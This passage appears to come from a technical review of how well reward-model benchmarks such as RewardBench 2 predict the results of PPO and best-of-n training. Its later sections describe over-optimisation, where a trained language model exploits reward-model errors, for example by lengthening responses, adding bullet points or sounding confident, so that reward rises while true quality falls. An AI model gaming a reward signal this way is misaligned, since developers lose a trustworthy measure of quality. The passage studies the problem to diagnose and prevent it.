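The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among Tulu's responses, yet they were among the worst for training Tulu. The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the models trained with them using PPO differ by only 1.2 points. Differences in accuracy seem to stop mattering once a well-matched reward model is reasonably good. However, tests like these can miss small effects, as the filtering comparison in *Poolwise* may have.

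These are the correlations with RewardBench 2 scores, calculated from the published results:

| | All 17 | Without the three trained on flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| PPO | 0.72 | −0.72 |

For PPO, the positive correlation in the first column comes entirely from three reward models that the researchers deliberately spoiled. Nobody choosing between serious reward models would consider those three, and among the other 14, models with higher benchmark scores tend to give worse PPO results. A developer who saw only the first column might therefore wrongly conclude that the benchmark predicts both uses fairly well.

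Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model. Gehrmann goes further and questions whether general benchmarks are much use, since what a reward model should reward depends on the application and its developer's policies.

### What agreement between benchmarks can show

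Scores from RewardBench 2, the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two halves of Preference Proxy Evaluations correlate with each other at 0.89 to 0.98 across the same 17 reward models. This is reasonable evidence that the benchmarks measure something in common, even though some use human votes and others check correctness.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the three spoiled reward models widen the range here as well. Without those models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations falls from 0.89 to 0.46. The correlation with the original RewardBench falls only from 0.97 to 0.90.

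Agreement between benchmarks also does not show that any of them predicts the outcome of training. All five reward models in the last two rows of the first table score higher on the original RewardBench than all nine in the first row, yet all five led to worse models after PPO. Several benchmarks can agree closely on the wrong choice of reward model if none of them measures how well a reward model suits the language model it will train.

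### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n selection, but not always for reinforcement learning, where the gaps between scores also matter. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses the language model tends to write.

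In the simplest case, the language model stores one adjustable number for each response, and a higher number makes the response more likely. One step of training changes that number in proportion to

probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, the bracketed term is close to zero for each of them and the language model hardly changes.

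Suppose 100 prompts have two responses each, and the language model starts out writing each response half the time. One reward model always scores the better response higher, but only by 0.02. Another separates the two responses by 0.8 but gets the order right on only 66 prompts.

| | Always right, gap of 0.02 | Right on 66 of 100, gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.0001 | 0.16 |
| Size of the first change | 0.005 | 0.2 |
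| Better response written after one step | 50.25% of the time | 53.2% |
| After unlimited training | 100% | 66% |

The inaccurate reward model is ahead at first because its steps are 40 times as large, but the accurate one catches up after about 70 steps. Which one produces the better model therefore depends on when the developer stops training. Developers usually stop early because long training against an imperfect reward model can make the trained model worse.

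Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 40 would fix this example, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even on a common scale, a reward model can have low variance if it separates good responses from terrible ones but gives nearly equal scores to the responses this language model writes. The same reward model can therefore have high variance for one language model and low variance for another. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to variance^(−1/3), so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger.

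They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. Three of the six were:

| | Trained on Pythia's own responses | Trained on UltraFeedback's responses | Squeezed ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.314 | 0.111 |
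| Accuracy on Pythia's responses | 66.0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | 63.0% | 76.2% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Over the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models raised the true reward more than unsqueezed ArmoRM did, even though ArmoRM's score was the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses, and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

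These correlations are very uncertain because they come from only six reward models, and the negative one depends heavily on the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, the reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise as much.

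### Variance in the scores and variance in the target

Reward variance describes the reward model's scores, while range restriction describes the human ratings used as the target. Annotators might rate ten responses anywhere from 0 to 4 while a reward model scores them all between 2.1 and 2.2. The ratings are then good for testing the reward model, but a model trained on its scores will improve slowly. If annotators instead give all ten a 4 and the reward model's scores vary widely, training will move fast, towards whatever the reward model happens to score highly. A developer can widen the spread of a reward model's scores by multiplying them, but multiplication can't recover distinctions that annotators never made.

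Noisy labels can shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores without changing their order, which pairwise accuracy wouldn't reveal. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer response A to response B, but everyone clicks the wrong button a fifth of the time. The recorded share for A is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 77%. With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training would score A above B by 1.21 instead of 2.94. Even unanimous preferences couldn't produce a gap above 1.39, so rescaling the scores wouldn't fully restore the difference between strong and moderate preferences.

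### Training experiments from 2026

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models against 13 reward models, with three runs for each combination. They again used ArmoRM as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 for all four language models, and in some settings it was negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain noticeably less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts.

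With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so it doesn't contradict the 0.77 that Frick and colleagues found. They also used a different training method and human votes, which could explain some of the difference.

Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy predicts poorly because it counts every wrong ranking equally. Some errors do no harm. If a reward model puts a bad response above a good one but scores both below the language model's current average, training will usually make neither more likely. An error can even help. Suppose a language model writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, and their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the first changes are

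excellent: 0.01 × (1 + 0.44) = 0.014
mediocre: 0.30 × (0.8 + 0.44) = 0.372

Training reinforces the mediocre response about 26 times as strongly, so the language model may keep producing it for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response −1 would prevent this.

The researchers tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected responses score below the language model's average. It usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4.

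Composite scores can have the same problem. In another experiment, a language model had to satisfy two formatting rules at once. When it already followed one rule far more often than the other, giving it half a point for each rule sometimes taught it only the easier one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both. When the two rules were about equally easy at the start, both kinds of reward tended to work.

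In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Their accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. But when the researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its quality improved steadily with one reward model and collapsed with the other, although the rewards kept rising in both runs.

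The researchers blame correct choices made for bad reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because it has bullet points. On the RewardBench 2 data, the reward model that failed gave reasons that didn't match a reference explanation for 37% of its correct choices, compared with 20% for the successful one. This could well be the cause, since a language model can add bullet points much more easily than sympathy. But two reward models can differ in many ways, and the successful one was a Qwen3 model, so the advantage of shared lineage that Malik and colleagues found might explain the result equally well.

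Lai and colleagues ran a better controlled comparison, training two kinds of reward model from the same Qwen3 model and the same data. They rewarded one for correct choices alone, and the other only when its choice was correct and its reasons were sound. They report that training against the second kind consistently produced better language models. The larger version of the second kind was also more accurate on RewardBench 2 (92.0% versus 88.1%), so sounder reasons may not account for all of the improvement in the language models.

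*Nemotron-Cascade* describes a similar failure with a more visible cause. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores by making responses longer, while length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *Nemotron-Cascade* also reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to better results after training.

A benchmark closer to the intended use may better predict downstream performance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences, reports a much higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve, though its developers ran this evaluation themselves.

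### Bad labels or something else

When training goes wrong, common explanations besides annotator error are distribution shift and over-optimisation. Distribution shift occurs when the reward model scores responses unlike those it was trained on. In over-optimisation, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The two overlap, because training gradually moves the language model towards responses that the reward model was never trained on.

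The experiments show that bad labels can cause failure but aren't needed for it. The three reward models with flipped labels did badly on the benchmark, in best-of-16 selection and in PPO. In the experiments with ArmoRM as the true reward, the accuracy tests could not contain human label errors, yet accuracy still failed to predict the gain. Flipped labels are a much cruder fault than ordinary disagreement or carelessness, so we can't infer from them how much harm typical annotation errors do.

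The results for the Llama-based reward models are harder to explain. All three had the same training data as some of the successful Tulu-based ones, so worse labels can't be the reason. Using them to select among the untrained Tulu model's responses also worked well, at least on the test prompts. Late over-optimisation doesn't easily explain the results either. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, and a late decline would have left a good early one, but the best gains were only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Low reward variance on the training prompts could explain this, as could a language model that began exploiting the reward model's errors almost at once.

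To separate the causes, a developer could train four kinds of reward model from the same starting point, with clean or deliberately noisy labels, and with responses either from the language model to be trained or from a different one. Each kind would need several training runs. At regular intervals, new annotators would compare the language model's latest responses, and the developer would measure the reward model's accuracy on those fresh labels. The causes should leave different patterns:

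| Main cause | Accuracy on a clean benchmark | Accuracy on the language model's first responses | Accuracy on its later responses | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many wrong labels | Low | Low | Low | Rises little or falls |
| Distribution shift from the start | High | Low | Low | Rises little or falls |
| Over-optimisation | High | High | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Low reward variance | High | High | High | Rises slowly |

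These patterns would be harder to tell apart if several causes were present, and the table wouldn't reveal a bias shared by all the annotators. If both the original and the new annotators mistake confidence for accuracy, the reward model will seem accurate throughout, and the language model will seem to improve as its answers sound more confident. To detect this, the developer would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on anyone's impression, such as the share of sampled factual claims that reliable sources support.
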